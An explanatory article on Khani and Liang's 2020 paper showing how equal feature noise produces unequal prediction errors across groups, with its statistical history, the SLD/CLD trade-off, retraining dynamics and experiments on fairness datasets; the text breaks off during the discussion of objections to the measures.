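# Feature Noise and Unequal Prediction Errors Across Groups: The 2020 Paper by Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang

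## What was known about noisy measurements and group differences before 2019

Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2020) that the same amount of random error in everyone's measured features makes a predictor err differently on groups whose true features are distributed differently. Khani and Liang, who both worked in computer science at Stanford University, presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

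Most of the statistics behind the 2020 result is much older. Psychologists worked it out in the 1920s to determine how far to trust a test score. Economists arrived at the same equation in the 1970s while trying to explain why employers might treat equally able workers differently. Machine learning researchers began studying unequal errors across groups much later, and they mostly looked for causes other than noisy measurements.

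### An exam score and the skill behind it

An admissions office cannot see a student's true knowledge of a subject, only an exam score that also depends on how the student slept, which questions came up and how tired the examiner was. The knowledge is a latent feature, z, which determines the outcome the office cares about but is not directly observed. The other influences on the score make up the feature noise, u, a random error with mean zero that is independent of everything else in the problem. The office observes the sum, x = z + u, and wants to predict a target y, such as the student's later grades, which is a linear function of knowledge, y = βz + α.

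Least squares is the standard way to fit a prediction line. It picks the line with the smallest average squared gap between the true value and the prediction. That line passes through the point of averages, and its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Since u is unrelated to z, both parts are easy to work out:

cov(x, y) = cov(z + u, βz + α) = β × var(z)

var(x) = var(z) + var(u)

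fitted slope = β × var(z) / (var(z) + var(u))

Any noise makes the fraction smaller than 1, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The noise ratio, Λ = var(u) / (var(z) + var(u)), is the share of the observed variance that comes from noise. The fitted slope is (1 − Λ)β, and the intercept is α plus Λβ times the mean of z.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with a latent feature z that has mean 1 and variance 1, measured as x with noise of variance 1. The target y equals z, so the true slope is 1. The fitted slope is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and since the line has to pass through the means, x = 1 and y = 1, the fitted line is 0.5x + 0.5.

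A student whose knowledge is 3 will have an average score of 3 over many sittings and an average prediction of 2. The average residual (the true value minus the prediction) is +1, so the line underestimates this student. A student whose knowledge is −1 gets an average prediction of 0, which is too high by 1. Predictions are correct on average only for students at the population mean.

The flatter line predicts better than the raw score, with an average squared error of 0.5 instead of 1, the variance of the noise. High scores are partly luck, and the best prediction has to allow for that. More data will not restore the slope, because the formula already describes an unlimited sample. Random error in the target, by contrast, leaves the fitted line where it was, given enough data. A missing feature is the extreme case of feature noise, since leaving a feature out is equivalent to observing it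 with infinite noise.

The best prediction also depends on who else is in the population. If average knowledge were 3 instead of 1, with the same variances, the fitted line would be 0.5x + 1.5, and the same student scoring 3 on the same exam would get a prediction of 3 instead of 2.

### Kelley's equation and the argument over test bias

The American psychologist Truman Kelley put this dependence to practical use in the 1920s, with an equation that estimates a person's true score from an observed one:

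estimated true score = ρx + (1 − ρ) × group mean

Here ρ is the reliability of the test, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. It equals 1 − Λ, so Kelley's equation is the same attenuated line, with the latent feature itself as the target. With ρ = 0.5 and a group mean of 1, the equation gives 0.5x + 0.5. Each person's estimate equals their observed score if the test is perfectly reliable, and the group mean if it has zero reliability.

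Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, describes drawbacks of the equation's estimates. The usual reason for preferring them to raw scores is their smaller error variance, but they are biased for individuals, too low for people well above the mean and too high for people well below it. They also depend on the choice of group, and in theory a person has a different estimate for every subgroup they belong to. For example, if the reliability is 0.5 and a student scores 3, the estimate is 2 when the group mean is 1 and 2.5 when the group mean is 2. Brennan adds that pulling men's scores toward the male mean and women's toward the female mean will very probably change the ranking of the whole population.

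This caused problems for research on test bias. The standard check, which goes back to a 1968 paper by Anne Cleary, fits a regression line in each group to predict later performance from test scores. If the slopes or intercepts differ, the test counts as biased. In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce described the consensus from forty years of such studies, which was that slopes seldom differ and that where intercepts differ, the minority group's is usually lower. A single line for everyone therefore overpredicts the performance of minority applicants.

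Noise in the test can produce that pattern by itself. Robert Linn and Charles Werts warned in 1971 that an unreliable predictor can create a difference between two groups' regression lines. Reilly (1973), in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*, added that under certain conditions, equal slopes and unequal intercepts should appear even when the test is a parallel form of the criterion, meaning a second version of what it predicts. This follows from Kelley's equation. If the test has the same reliability ρ in both groups, both lines have slope ρ, but each line's intercept is (1 − ρ) times its group's mean. The intercepts differ by (1 − ρ) times the gap between the means, and the group with the lower mean has the lower line. So a test that measures the right skill equally well in both groups still fails Cleary's check unless it is perfectly reliable or the means are equal.

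None of this proves that noise caused the intercept gaps in any particular study. Aguinis and colleagues ran simulations over more than three million combinations of sample size, reliability, group difference and other conditions, and concluded only that the gaps could be statistical artifacts. They also doubted the results on slopes, because most studies were too small to detect a difference. They calculated that one study, with 17,020 white and 1,212 African American workers, had about a 10% chance of finding the slope difference in question.

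### Why an employer gains by looking at the group

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, applied the same reasoning to hiring. Unlike the employers in Gary Becker's earlier theory of discrimination, the employer in his model has no distaste for black or female workers. The employer cannot see skill and has only a test score, which equals skill plus random error. If the employer knows nothing else, the best prediction is the attenuated line for the whole population. If the employer also knows each applicant's race, and believes that social disadvantage has held black applicants back, the best prediction also gives some weight to race. When skill varies equally within both groups, the prediction lines for the two groups are parallel, and the line for black applicants is lower, so a black applicant is predicted to have less skill than a white applicant with the same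 score.

An employer who predicts skill from a noisy test can reduce the error by using group membership. Suppose two equally large groups have mean skills of 0 and 2, with a skill variance of 1 inside each group and a noise variance of 1 for everybody. Skill then has a variance of 2 in the whole population. The best-fitting line that ignores group membership has an average squared error of (2 × 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. A separate intercept for each group lowers the error to (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the test had no noise, both errors would be zero and the group label would not improve the prediction.

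Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote the prediction in Kelley's form, as a weighted average of the individual's score and the group mean, and noted that test theorists call the weight on the score reliability. They accepted Phelps's algebra but disputed his view that lower predictions for equal scores are discrimination. Phelps had written that "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." Aigner and Cain replied that a score matters only as a sign of skill, and that each group's average pay matches its average productivity if the employer is right about the group means. They set mistaken beliefs aside because they thought competition would weed out employers who were persistently wrong.

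Whether paying workers their predicted skill counts as discrimination depends on which workers one compares. Aigner and Cain (1974), in *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, an earlier version of the article, separated several tests for discrimination. An employer who pays this way passes the tests of paying for expected output and of paying each group in proportion to what it produces, but fails the test of equal pay for individuals of equal ability. In the example above, workers with a true skill of 2 get an average prediction of 2 if they are from the group with mean 2, but only 1 if they are from the group with mean 0. Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing". They traced the difference in means to discrimination before people reach the labour market, such as in schooling, and expected the inequality to shrink as employers learned more about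 their workers.

They did not think equal noise explained labour market discrimination well, though, and put more weight on tests that are less reliable for one group. In their extreme case, two groups have identical skills, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for black workers, and the employer hires only people whose predicted skill is above average. The employer then hires half of the white workers and none of the black workers. Even so, they doubted that statistical theories explain much discrimination under standard economic assumptions.

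In the main text of the 2020 paper, Khani and Liang cite Phelps, but not Kelley, Linn and Werts, or Aigner and Cain. They mention Phelps alongside the economist Kenneth Arrow as earlier work on disparities between groups, but do not use Phelps's hiring equation. For attenuation, they cite 1934 work by the economist Ragnar Frisch and textbooks on measurement error.

### How fairness research explained unequal errors by 2019

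By 2019 a large literature measured and tried to remove differences in error between groups. Fewer papers asked where the differences came from. Khani and Liang found several explanations in circulation, most of which suppose that the data are worse in some way for one group:

- One group supplies fewer training examples, so the model learns its patterns less well.
- The features are noisier or less predictive for one group, as when some students sit an exam in their second language.
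- The targets are biased, for example because supervisors mark down one group's work and the model learns to predict the marks.
- The true function differs, so that the same knowledge leads to different grades in the two groups and no single model fits both.
- The system has to make a hard yes-or-no decision. If the groups have different distributions of risk, one cut-off can produce different error rates even when the risk estimates are accurate.

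Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave the most systematic account of this kind. They define the level of discrimination as the absolute difference between two groups' average errors, and split each group's error into three parts. For squared error the parts work as follows. Start with the best possible prediction from the observed variables, including group membership. The error that even this prediction makes is the noise. Next, imagine training the model on many different random samples and averaging its predictions. The squared distance between that average and the best possible prediction is the bias, and the spread of the individual models around their average is the variance. With N, B and V for the group averages of noise, bias and variance, the expected discrimination level is

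|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

A gap in variance often means too few examples from one group, and a gap in bias means that the type of model suits one group better. A gap in noise is harder to deal with because, as Chen and colleagues proved, no model can then equalise the groups' errors without more information or more bias or variance. They split the errors this way in predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book review ratings. For cancer patients, the accuracy of the mortality predictions varied by up to 20% between groups. They argued that collecting better data is often preferable to constraining the model.

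Chen and colleagues use "noise" to mean how unpredictable the outcome remains once the observed features are known, whatever the reason. This noise can be large even when every measurement is exact, if the outcome depends on something nobody recorded. Feature noise, which is error in the inputs, is one possible source of that unpredictability. In the exam example with the line 0.5x + 0.5, knowledge determines the target completely and the feature noise has a variance of 1. Noise in Chen and colleagues' sense is 0.5 there, and it would be zero if the office could observe knowledge directly.

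Feature noise can also contribute to their bias term. In the hiring example, with group means of 0 and 2, the best prediction uses group membership and has an average squared error of 0.5 in each group. A line fitted without group membership has an error of about 0.67. Both groups have the same amount of noise, in either sense of the word, and the extra 0.17 is bias.

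## The 2020 result: equal noise, unequal errors

In the hiring example, the line fitted without group membership underestimates workers from the group with mean skill 2 by a third of a point on average, and overestimates workers from the other group by the same amount. Khani and Liang derived formulas for such gaps, for any number of features and for groups that differ in mean, variance and size.

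### The setup and two ways to measure a gap

Each person belongs to one of two groups, g = 0 or g = 1, and has latent features z that determine the target through y = βᵀz + α. With one feature, this is the earlier exam example. With several, z and β are lists of numbers, and βᵀz is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The predictor receives x = z + u instead of z. The noise u can have any distribution with mean zero, and some features can be noisier than others, but the distribution is the same for every person.

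Both groups have the same β and α, the targets are correct, the sample is unlimited, and the output is a number rather than a yes-or-no decision. So none of the explanations common in 2019 can account for a gap in their errors.

Khani and Liang look at two losses for a prediction ŷ: the residual, y − ŷ, and the squared error, (y − ŷ)². They admit that calling the residual a "loss" stretches the term, since a negative residual is no better than zero.

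For either loss, the statistical loss discrepancy (SLD) is the absolute difference between the two groups' averages. With E[ ] for an average over people and noise,

SLD = |E[loss | g = 1] − E[loss | g = 0]|

The counterfactual loss discrepancy (CLD) compares each person with an imagined counterpart who has the same latent features but the other group label. If L₁ and L₀ are a person's expected losses under the two labels, averaged over the noise, then

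CLD = E[ |L₁ − L₀| ]

Because CLD holds z fixed, it measures only unequal treatment of people with equal knowledge or skill. If one group has less knowledge because it had worse schools, CLD does not count that gap. Some statisticians also doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing only a person's race or sex.

A predictor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Khani and Liang prove this in Proposition 4 with a population of two types of people, A and B. Type A makes up a quarter of group one and three quarters of group two. Suppose a predictor has a loss of 1 on type A and 2 on type B in both groups. Then CLD is zero. But the average loss is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75 in group one and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 in group two, so SLD is 0.5.

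If the losses are swapped in group two only, so that type A gets 2 and type B gets 1, group two's average rises to 1.75. This equals group one's average, so SLD is zero. But everyone's loss would change by 1 if they had the other group label, so CLD is 1.

### Why the population matters once features are noisy

Without noise, x equals z, and least squares with unlimited data recovers the true line. Every residual is zero, so SLD and CLD are zero too. But in her doctoral thesis, *Causes, measurement, and mitigation of loss discrepancy* (2021), Khani showed that models with more parameters than training examples can rely on irrelevant features and produce loss discrepancy even when the features are noiseless and fully determine the target.

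With noise, an observed x could have come from many different latent values. Suppose the target is any function of the latent features, y = f(z), straight or curved. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of f(z) over all the latent values that could lie behind x:

E[y | x] = ∫ f(z) p(z) q(x − z) dz / ∫ p(z) q(x − z) dz

Here p(z) is how common the latent value z is in the population, and q(x − z) is how likely noise is to turn z into x. Because the formula includes p(z), predictions from a model more flexible than the straight line in the exam example would still depend on the rest of the population.

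The best prediction can depend heavily on how the feature is distributed in the population. Khani and Liang plot the case f(z) = z³ + 5z² with normally distributed noise of variance 1. For someone whose observed feature is 3, the best prediction is 33.5 if z has mean 1 and variance 1 in the population, and 79 if z has mean 3 and the same variance. Without noise, it would be 72 in both populations.

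This holds for every kind of predictor, but the exact formulas for SLD and CLD hold only for the best linear predictor, which least squares finds. The best linear predictor can differ from the best possible predictor even when the true function is a straight line, because in a population that mixes two groups, the best possible prediction is usually a curve.

### A predictor that cannot see the group

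A group-blind predictor is a least squares predictor that uses only x. Its CLD is zero for both losses because people with the same z have the same distribution of x, whatever their group.

To find SLD, start from the attenuated line. With several features, the noise ratio becomes a matrix, Λ = (var(z) + var(u))⁻¹ var(u), where the variances are covariance matrices. The fitted slope is β̂ = β − Λβ, so Λβ is the part of the true slope that goes missing. If μ is the mean of z over the whole population, the intercept is α + (Λβ)ᵀμ. Subtracting the prediction from the true value gives

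residual = (Λβ)ᵀ(z − μ) − β̂ᵀu

The second term is the luck of the measurement and averages to zero in both groups. The first grows with a person's distance from the population mean. So a group's average residual depends only on how far the group's mean is from the population's. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the group means and Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. The population mean is the average of the two, weighted by group size, which gives

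average residual when g = 1: P(g=0) × (Λβ)ᵀΔμ

average residual when g = 0: −P(g=1) × (Λβ)ᵀΔμ

The signs are opposite. With a single feature and a positive slope, the line underestimates the group with the higher mean and overestimates the group with the lower one. The smaller group has the larger average residual, because the population mean lies closer to the larger group. The difference between the two lines above is

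residual SLD = |(Λβ)ᵀΔμ|

For the squared error, use the fact that an average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The variance of the residuals in a group is (Λβ)ᵀ var(z|g) (Λβ) plus a noise term, β̂ᵀ var(u) β̂. The noise term is the same in both groups and cancels in the comparison. Writing ΔΣ for var(z | g=1) − var(z | g=0), the rest is

squared-error SLD = |(Λβ)ᵀΔΣ(Λβ) − (P(g=1) − P(g=0)) × ((Λβ)ᵀΔμ)²|

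The first part comes from unequal variances. The line's errors are larger for people far from the mean, and a more varied group has more such people. The second part comes from the squared average residuals and is zero if the groups are the same size. If the larger group is more varied, the two parts have opposite signs and can cancel. The formulas for the residuals and squared errors together make up the paper's Proposition 1.

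Khani and Liang illustrate this result with one feature z, a target y = z and noise of variance 1. In the green group (g = 0), z is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 0.5. In the orange group (g = 1), it has mean 4 and variance 1. In the paper's text, they describe orange as the larger group, but the paper's numbers and the line on their conference slides fit only if two thirds of people are green.

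With those sizes, the population mean is 2. The variance of z is 8/3, the sum of an average variance of 2/3 within the groups and a variance of 2 between them. The noise ratio is therefore 1/(8/3 + 1) = 3/11, and the fitted line is 8/11·x + 6/11. Orange people average 2 above the population mean, so the line underestimates them by 2 × 3/11, or 0.55, on average. Green people average 1 below it, so the line overestimates them by 0.27 on average. The average squared error is 0.90 for orange and 0.64 for green.

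A curved group-blind predictor would not remove the gap in residuals, because at almost every score the average orange person has a higher z than the average green person. The best prediction for someone of unknown group lies between the two averages, so it is too low for orange people and too high for green people on average.

### A predictor that can see the group

A group-aware predictor is a least squares predictor that uses both x and g. It has the same slope for all groups and a separate intercept for each. As with the employer in Phelps's model, the group label improves its predictions only because the features are noisy.

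Because each group has its own intercept, each group's line passes through that group's point of averages. So the average residual is zero in both groups, and residual SLD is zero. It also means that only differences between people in the same group help to set the slope. The noise ratio that matters is then Λ', which uses the average variance of z within groups instead of its variance in the whole population. The slope is β̂ = β − Λ'β, and the intercept for group g is α + (Λ'β)ᵀμ_g, where μ_g is that group's mean. The residual has the same form as before, with the group mean in place of the population mean:

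residual = (Λ'β)ᵀ(z − μ_g) − β̂ᵀu

When the target is z itself, this is Kelley's equation with a shared reliability for both groups.

The averages of these residuals are zero, so only their variances can differ, and

squared-error SLD = |(Λ'β)ᵀΔΣ(Λ'β)|

The difference between the two intercepts, (Λ'β)ᵀΔμ, is the weight that the predictor puts on group membership. Changing a person's label while keeping z the same moves the expected prediction by exactly this amount, so

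residual CLD = |(Λ'β)ᵀΔμ|

For the squared error, the effect of the label depends on the person. A change of label replaces the distance from one group mean with the distance from the other, and the average effect is

squared-error CLD = |(Λ'β)ᵀΔμ| × E[ |(Λ'β)ᵀ(2z − μ₁ − μ₀)| ]

These four formulas make up Proposition 2. In the green and orange example, the average variance within groups is 2/3, so Λ' = 1/(2/3 + 1) = 0.6. The fitted line is 0.4x + 1.8g + 0.6, which gives 0.4x + 0.6 for green people and 0.4x + 2.4 for orange people.

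| | Group-blind line | Group-aware line |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual, orange | 0.55 | 0 |
| Average residual, green | −0.27 | 0 |
| Residual SLD | 0.82 | 0 |
| Residual CLD | 0 | 1.8 |
| Average squared error, orange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Average squared error, green | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Average squared error, everyone | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Squared-error SLD | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Squared-error CLD | 0 | 3.3 |

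### The trade-off, and who pays for it

The group-aware line is more accurate for both groups, and its errors average to zero within each. Its disadvantage is that people with the same z get different predictions depending on their group. For someone with z = 2.5, halfway between the group means, the group-blind line gives an expected prediction of 2.36 regardless of group. The group-aware line gives 1.6 if the person is green and 3.4 if they are orange.

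At this midpoint, the group-aware line is off by 0.9 for both people, too low for the green person and too high for the orange one. Their expected squared errors are therefore identical and don't show the unequal treatment, but the residual does because it keeps the sign of the error. Which direction is harmful depends on how the prediction is used. An underestimate harms a job applicant, but when a court predicts someone's risk of crime, an overestimate harms them.

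The group-blind and group-aware lines give the same expected prediction at z = 0.17 for green people and z = 5.67 for orange people. Switching to the group-aware line lowers the expected prediction for about 88% of green people and raises it for about 95% of orange people. If high predictions are desirable, most green people therefore do worse and most orange people do better. On average, the switch only corrects the group-blind line's predictions, which were too high for green people and too low for orange people. But it makes predictions worse for the most able green people. At z = 4, a green person's expected prediction falls from 3.45 to 2.2.

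The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, based on the 2020 paper, describes a fictitious city that wants to hire everyone with a skill above zero but sees only exam scores. It wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting each unqualified person hired and each qualified person rejected as one mistake. If skill and noise are normally distributed, the best cut-off score for a group is

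cut-off = −(mean skill) × var(noise) / var(skill)

When both variances equal 1, the cut-off is 1 for a group with a mean skill of −1 and 0 for a group with a mean of 0. An applicant with a true skill of 1 is qualified in either group, but passes 84% of the time in the group with the higher mean and only 50% of the time in the other. More noise in the exam moves the cut-offs further apart.

In the example, letting the predictor see the group removes a residual SLD of 0.82 but creates a residual CLD of 1.8. The CLD created is never smaller than the SLD removed, because the total variance of z includes the differences between groups. A group-blind predictor treats those differences as part of the signal, so it puts more weight on the score than a group-aware one does. As the noise grows without limit, the group-blind predictions approach the population average and the group-aware predictions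 approach each group's average. The SLD removed and the CLD created both approach the difference between the groups' average targets, which is 3 in the example.

Khani and Liang conclude that using group membership reduces SLD and increases CLD. For residuals this always holds, except when both are zero. For squared error, their own formulas allow SLD to increase instead. If the green and orange groups were equally large, the group-blind line would have average squared errors of 0.77 for orange and 0.73 for green, a gap of 0.03. The group-aware line would have errors of 0.51 and 0.35, a gap of 0.16. Both groups would get better predictions, but the gap between them would be about five times as wide. This seems a good reason not to judge a predictor by its squared-error SLD alone.

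The trade-off also applies only to predictors that minimise squared error. In the example, one could use the raw score x as the prediction. Its residual is the noise with the sign reversed, so it has the same average and spread in both groups and under either label. SLD and CLD are then zero for both losses. But the average squared error is 1 in both groups, which is higher than either fitted line gives for either group.

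## When the groups change, and the tests on real data

The formulas so far apply to predictions for the population that supplied the training data, but groups change. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of women, whom universities once refused to admit, and argues that gaps with such a history could, and probably should, close over time. In *Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups for Linear Regression* (2019), an earlier version of the 2020 paper, Khani and Liang had already asked how long a predictor's errors would keep reflecting a gap that no longer existed.

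### What each predictor does after the gap closes

Let Δμ_train be the difference between the group means in the training data, and Δμ_test the difference among the people who need predictions now. The noise ratios Λ and Λ' come from the training data, because least squares fits the line there. For residuals, the earlier formulas become

group-blind SLD = |(Λβ)ᵀΔμ_test|

group-blind CLD = 0

group-aware SLD = |(Λ'β)ᵀ(Δμ_train − Δμ_test)|

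group-aware CLD = |(Λ'β)ᵀΔμ_train|

A group-blind predictor applies the same line to everyone, so its average errors can differ between groups only if the groups currently differ. As soon as the group means become equal, its residual SLD disappears without retraining. A group-aware predictor has the old difference in means built into its group weight, and it keeps adding that weight to one group's predictions even after the means become equal.

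These formulas give the size of the effect. In the hiring example, with group means of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 2, the group-blind line is 0.67x, and the group-aware lines are 0.5x − 0.5 for the lower group and 0.5x + 0.5 for the higher one. If the lower group's mean then rises to 1, the groups become identical.

After the change, the group-blind line's residual SLD falls from 0.67 to 0, but it underestimates both groups by 0.33 on average because it still pulls predictions toward the old population mean of 0. The group-aware line's residual SLD rises from 0 to 1. It is still right on average for the group that did not change, but its predictions for the group that improved are 1 point too low on average. It is also no longer the more accurate line, since its average squared error rises from 0.5 to 1 while the group-blind line's stays at 0.67.

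If the difference in means had shrunk only from 2 to 1.2, both lines would have a residual SLD of 0.4. The group-aware line has the lower residual SLD if the difference shrinks by less than that, and the group-blind line does if it shrinks by more.

### How fast new data correct the group weight

Proposition 3 of the paper deals with retraining. At first the groups have means −μ and μ. Then the first group's mean moves to μ, while the covariance matrix of the features stays the same within both groups. A share t of the training data dates from before the change. Writing M for (var(z|g) + var(u))⁻¹, let

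c₁ = (M var(u) β)ᵀ(2μ)

c₂ = (M μμᵀ M var(u) β)ᵀ(2μ)

Khani and Liang prove that the group-aware predictor's residual SLD on the new population lies between t(c₁ − |c₂|) and t(c₁ + |c₂|). Its residual CLD equals its residual SLD, because once the groups have the same distribution of features, only the group weight makes their predictions differ. The group-blind predictor's SLD and CLD are zero for every t.

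The constant c₁ is the gap right after the change, when all the training data are old. The c₂ term accounts for a side effect of mixing old and new data. The features of the group that changed vary more in the mixture than they did at any one time, and this higher variance lowers the noise ratio.

The fraction t can describe repeated retraining. The developer starts with one batch of old data. Each round, the developer predicts the targets for a new batch of the same size, then adds that batch to the training data with its correct targets. After K new batches, the old batch makes up t = 1/(K + 1) of the data, so the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(K + 1).

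In the example with means of −1 and 1, the training data have a difference in means of 2t and an average within-group variance of 1 + 2t(1 − t). The gap is therefore t / (1 + t(1 − t)), which gives these values:

| New batches (K) | Share of old data (t) | Group-aware gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The first new batch removes more than half of the gap, but the last tenth takes a long time to disappear. A developer who knew the date of the change could discard the old batch, which sets t to zero and removes the gap immediately.

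This rate is probably optimistic for uses such as hiring, because it assumes that the developer learns the correct target for everyone in each new batch. The Stanford AI Lab post points out that a real employer does not hire everyone. If a predictor underestimates a group, the employer hires fewer of its members and sees less of the evidence that would correct the group weight. The post also describes a feedback loop in which low acceptance rates discourage women, who then do worse on the exam. In that case, the means might never become equal.

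### Three data sets, four ways of splitting them

Khani and Liang tested their results on three data sets that fairness researchers often use. One covers 1,994 communities in the United States, and the task is to predict their rates of violent crime. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) page, it combines data from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and 1995 FBI crime figures. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the data set to a project that helped police departments find similar precincts and share experience.

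These data were imperfect before anyone added noise. The compilers left out cities with faulty rape counts, many of them in the Midwest, and clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Police figures are missing for 1,675 communities. Khani and Liang replaced eight features about racial composition with a single label marking whether a community was in the half with the largest white share. The groups therefore consist of communities rather than individual people. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a different split as typical, based on the share of African American residents.

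The law school data cover 20,798 students, and the target is their final grade average. The features include undergraduate grades, scores on the LSAT (the law school admission test) and first-year grades. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) describes the data as records of students who took the bar exam, so they leave out students who dropped out earlier. Khani and Liang split the students by race and, separately, by sex.

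The last data set has 649 secondary school students in Portugal, split by sex, and the target is their final grade. The grades are almost certainly for Portuguese, although Khani and Liang describe them as mathematics results from one school. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014) page lists two schools and two subjects, and the 2021 survey of data sets gives 395 students for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese. The features include the grades from the first two periods of the year, which strongly predict the final one.

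The table shows the differences between the groups. Khani and Liang rescaled every feature and target to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a difference of 1 in the mean target is one standard deviation.

| Split | Share in group 1 | Difference in mean target | Difference in target variance | Distance between feature means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, by race | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 5.62 |
| Law school, by race | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 2.24 |
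| Law school, by sex | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Secondary school, by sex | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 1.40 |

The last column adds up differences over all the features, so it tends to be larger for data sets with more features. Dividing by the number of features gives about 0.59 standard deviations per feature for the communities (91 features) and about 0.45 for the law school split by race (25 features), so these two are much closer together than their totals are. The average is about 0.08 for the law school split by sex and about 0.24 for the secondary school (33 features).

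### The effect of added noise

For each split, Khani and Liang fitted a group-blind and a group-aware line to a random 80% of the records and measured the errors on the other 20%. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. In one version, they added independent normal noise with the same variance to every feature except the group label. In the other, they put the features in a random order and added noise with a variance of 10,000 to one feature after another, which is almost the same as leaving them out.

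Khani and Liang could measure SLD directly but not CLD, because the latent features are not observed. They used the size of the group weight as a stand-in for residual CLD. The two are equal only if people with the same latent features would have the same observed features in either group, apart from the group label. They call this a strong assumption and accept that it does not hold in practice.

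Both kinds of noise raised the average squared error in every data set. Equal noise raised it smoothly, while leaving out features produced jumps when an important one went. The gaps between groups behaved differently in each split:

- **Communities, by race.** The group-blind line's residual gap grew with the noise. The squared-error gap grew as well. The two groups are the same size, so the part of the formula that depends on group size is zero, and unequal variances have to account for the growth in squared error.
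- **Law school, by race.** The group-blind line's residual gap grew, and so did its squared-error gap, with the larger errors falling on the minority. White students make up 86% of the data, so the population mean is close to theirs. The group-aware line's squared-error gap did not grow, as one would expect when the groups vary about equally.
- **Law school, by sex.** Neither gap grew. Men and women in these data have almost the same average grades and similar features.
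- **Secondary school, by sex.** The group-blind line's residual gap grew, but the squared-error gap did not. Khani and Liang put this down to the groups' similar sizes and variances.

The group-aware line's residual gap stayed at zero throughout. Its group weight grew with the noise wherever the groups had different means, and stayed close to the group-blind line's residual SLD. So the trade-off between SLD and CLD appeared in these data too, to the extent that the group weight is a fair substitute for CLD.

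In the introduction to the 2019 version, Khani and Liang claim that noise does not affect the gap in the law school data because the groups there have similar means and variances. The results support this only when the groups are split by sex. When they are split by race, their average grades differ by 0.87 standard deviations, and the gap grows with noise.

Some of these results were almost inevitable. When noise drowns out every feature, both lines can only predict averages, so the group-blind line's residual gap must equal the difference in the groups' average targets. That difference is 1.10 for the communities, 0.87 for the law school by race, 0.26 for the secondary school and 0.005 for the law school by sex. This holds without any assumption about latent features or a linear true function. The same reasoning gives the law school split by race an eventual squared-error gap of a little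 over 0.5 for the group-blind line and 0.01 for the group-aware one. The group-aware line's residual gap is also automatically zero in the training data.

The experiments are more informative about moderate noise. Khani and Liang accept that their data do not meet the theory's assumptions. Even so, adding moderate noise to these already flawed features widened the gaps in the splits where the groups' means, variances and sizes suggested it would.

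The experimenters added the noise themselves and made it independent and equal for everyone, so the tests cannot show how much of the gap in the original data came from measurement error. Finding that out would require knowing how noisy the original features were, for example by comparing scores from two sittings of the same exam.

### The re-weighting test

To test Proposition 3, Khani and Liang needed a population in which the groups had become equal. They used linear programming to weight the records so that the groups had the same average features and average targets. They then trained both lines on 1,000 records from the original data and K times as many from the re-weighted data, and measured the errors on the re-weighted data.

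The group-blind line had no residual gap from the start. The group-aware line's gap shrank at a rate of about 1/K, consistent with the proposition.

The result for the group-blind line follows from the design. For any linear predictor that does not use the group label, the residual gap is

|β̂ᵀΔμ_x − Δμ_y|

where Δμ_x and Δμ_y are the differences in average observed features and average targets. The weights set both differences to zero, so every such predictor would have passed, however badly it fitted the data. Khani and Liang derive this formula in an appendix and note the implication for equal means.

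The group-aware line's gap also had to disappear eventually. In the re-weighted data the group label has no correlation with the features or the target, so a line fitted to those data alone gives the label a weight of zero. The test could only check how fast the gap disappeared, and the proposition's prediction about speed was correct even though the data do not meet its assumptions.

The re-weighted population contains the original records in different proportions. If better schools closed a real gap between two groups, they might also change how exam scores relate to later grades. The group-aware line would then need more than a new group weight.

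## Measuring and correcting the gap, from 2020 to 2026

SLD and CLD both measure the gap in errors, and both have known weaknesses. Khani and Liang discuss these weaknesses and defend the measures for limited purposes. They write much less about how to correct the gap, but their formulas show what several remedies would do.

### Objections to the two measures

SLD can mislead when the data do not represent the groups. Khani and Liang give the example of predicting loan defaults from data that include only applicants the lender accepted. If the lender accepted only the safest applicants from one group, a model could be perfectly accurate for that group in the data and still make many mistakes on new applicants. They therefore consider SLD valid only if the sample is representative.

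CLD has a deeper problem. Statisticians such as Paul Holland and David Freedman object to asking what effect race or sex has, because nobody can define what the same person would be like if their race or sex were different. Khani and Liang reply that social scientists get around this by studying something changeable that signals group membership. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, for example, changed the names on job applications and measured the effect on interviews. This reply suits CLD quite well, since CLD changes only the group label that the predictor receives, which is easy to edit.

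Another objection is that race and sex come before nearly everything else in a person's life, including their knowledge and skills. Comparing people with the same z therefore leaves out any effect that group membership had on z, a problem called post-treatment bias. Khani and Liang consider this serious but think CLD can still be used to answer a narrower question that matters in discrimination law, which is whether an employer treats people differently when they are equally able to do the job. Under that test, the employer is not responsible for gaps that already existed.

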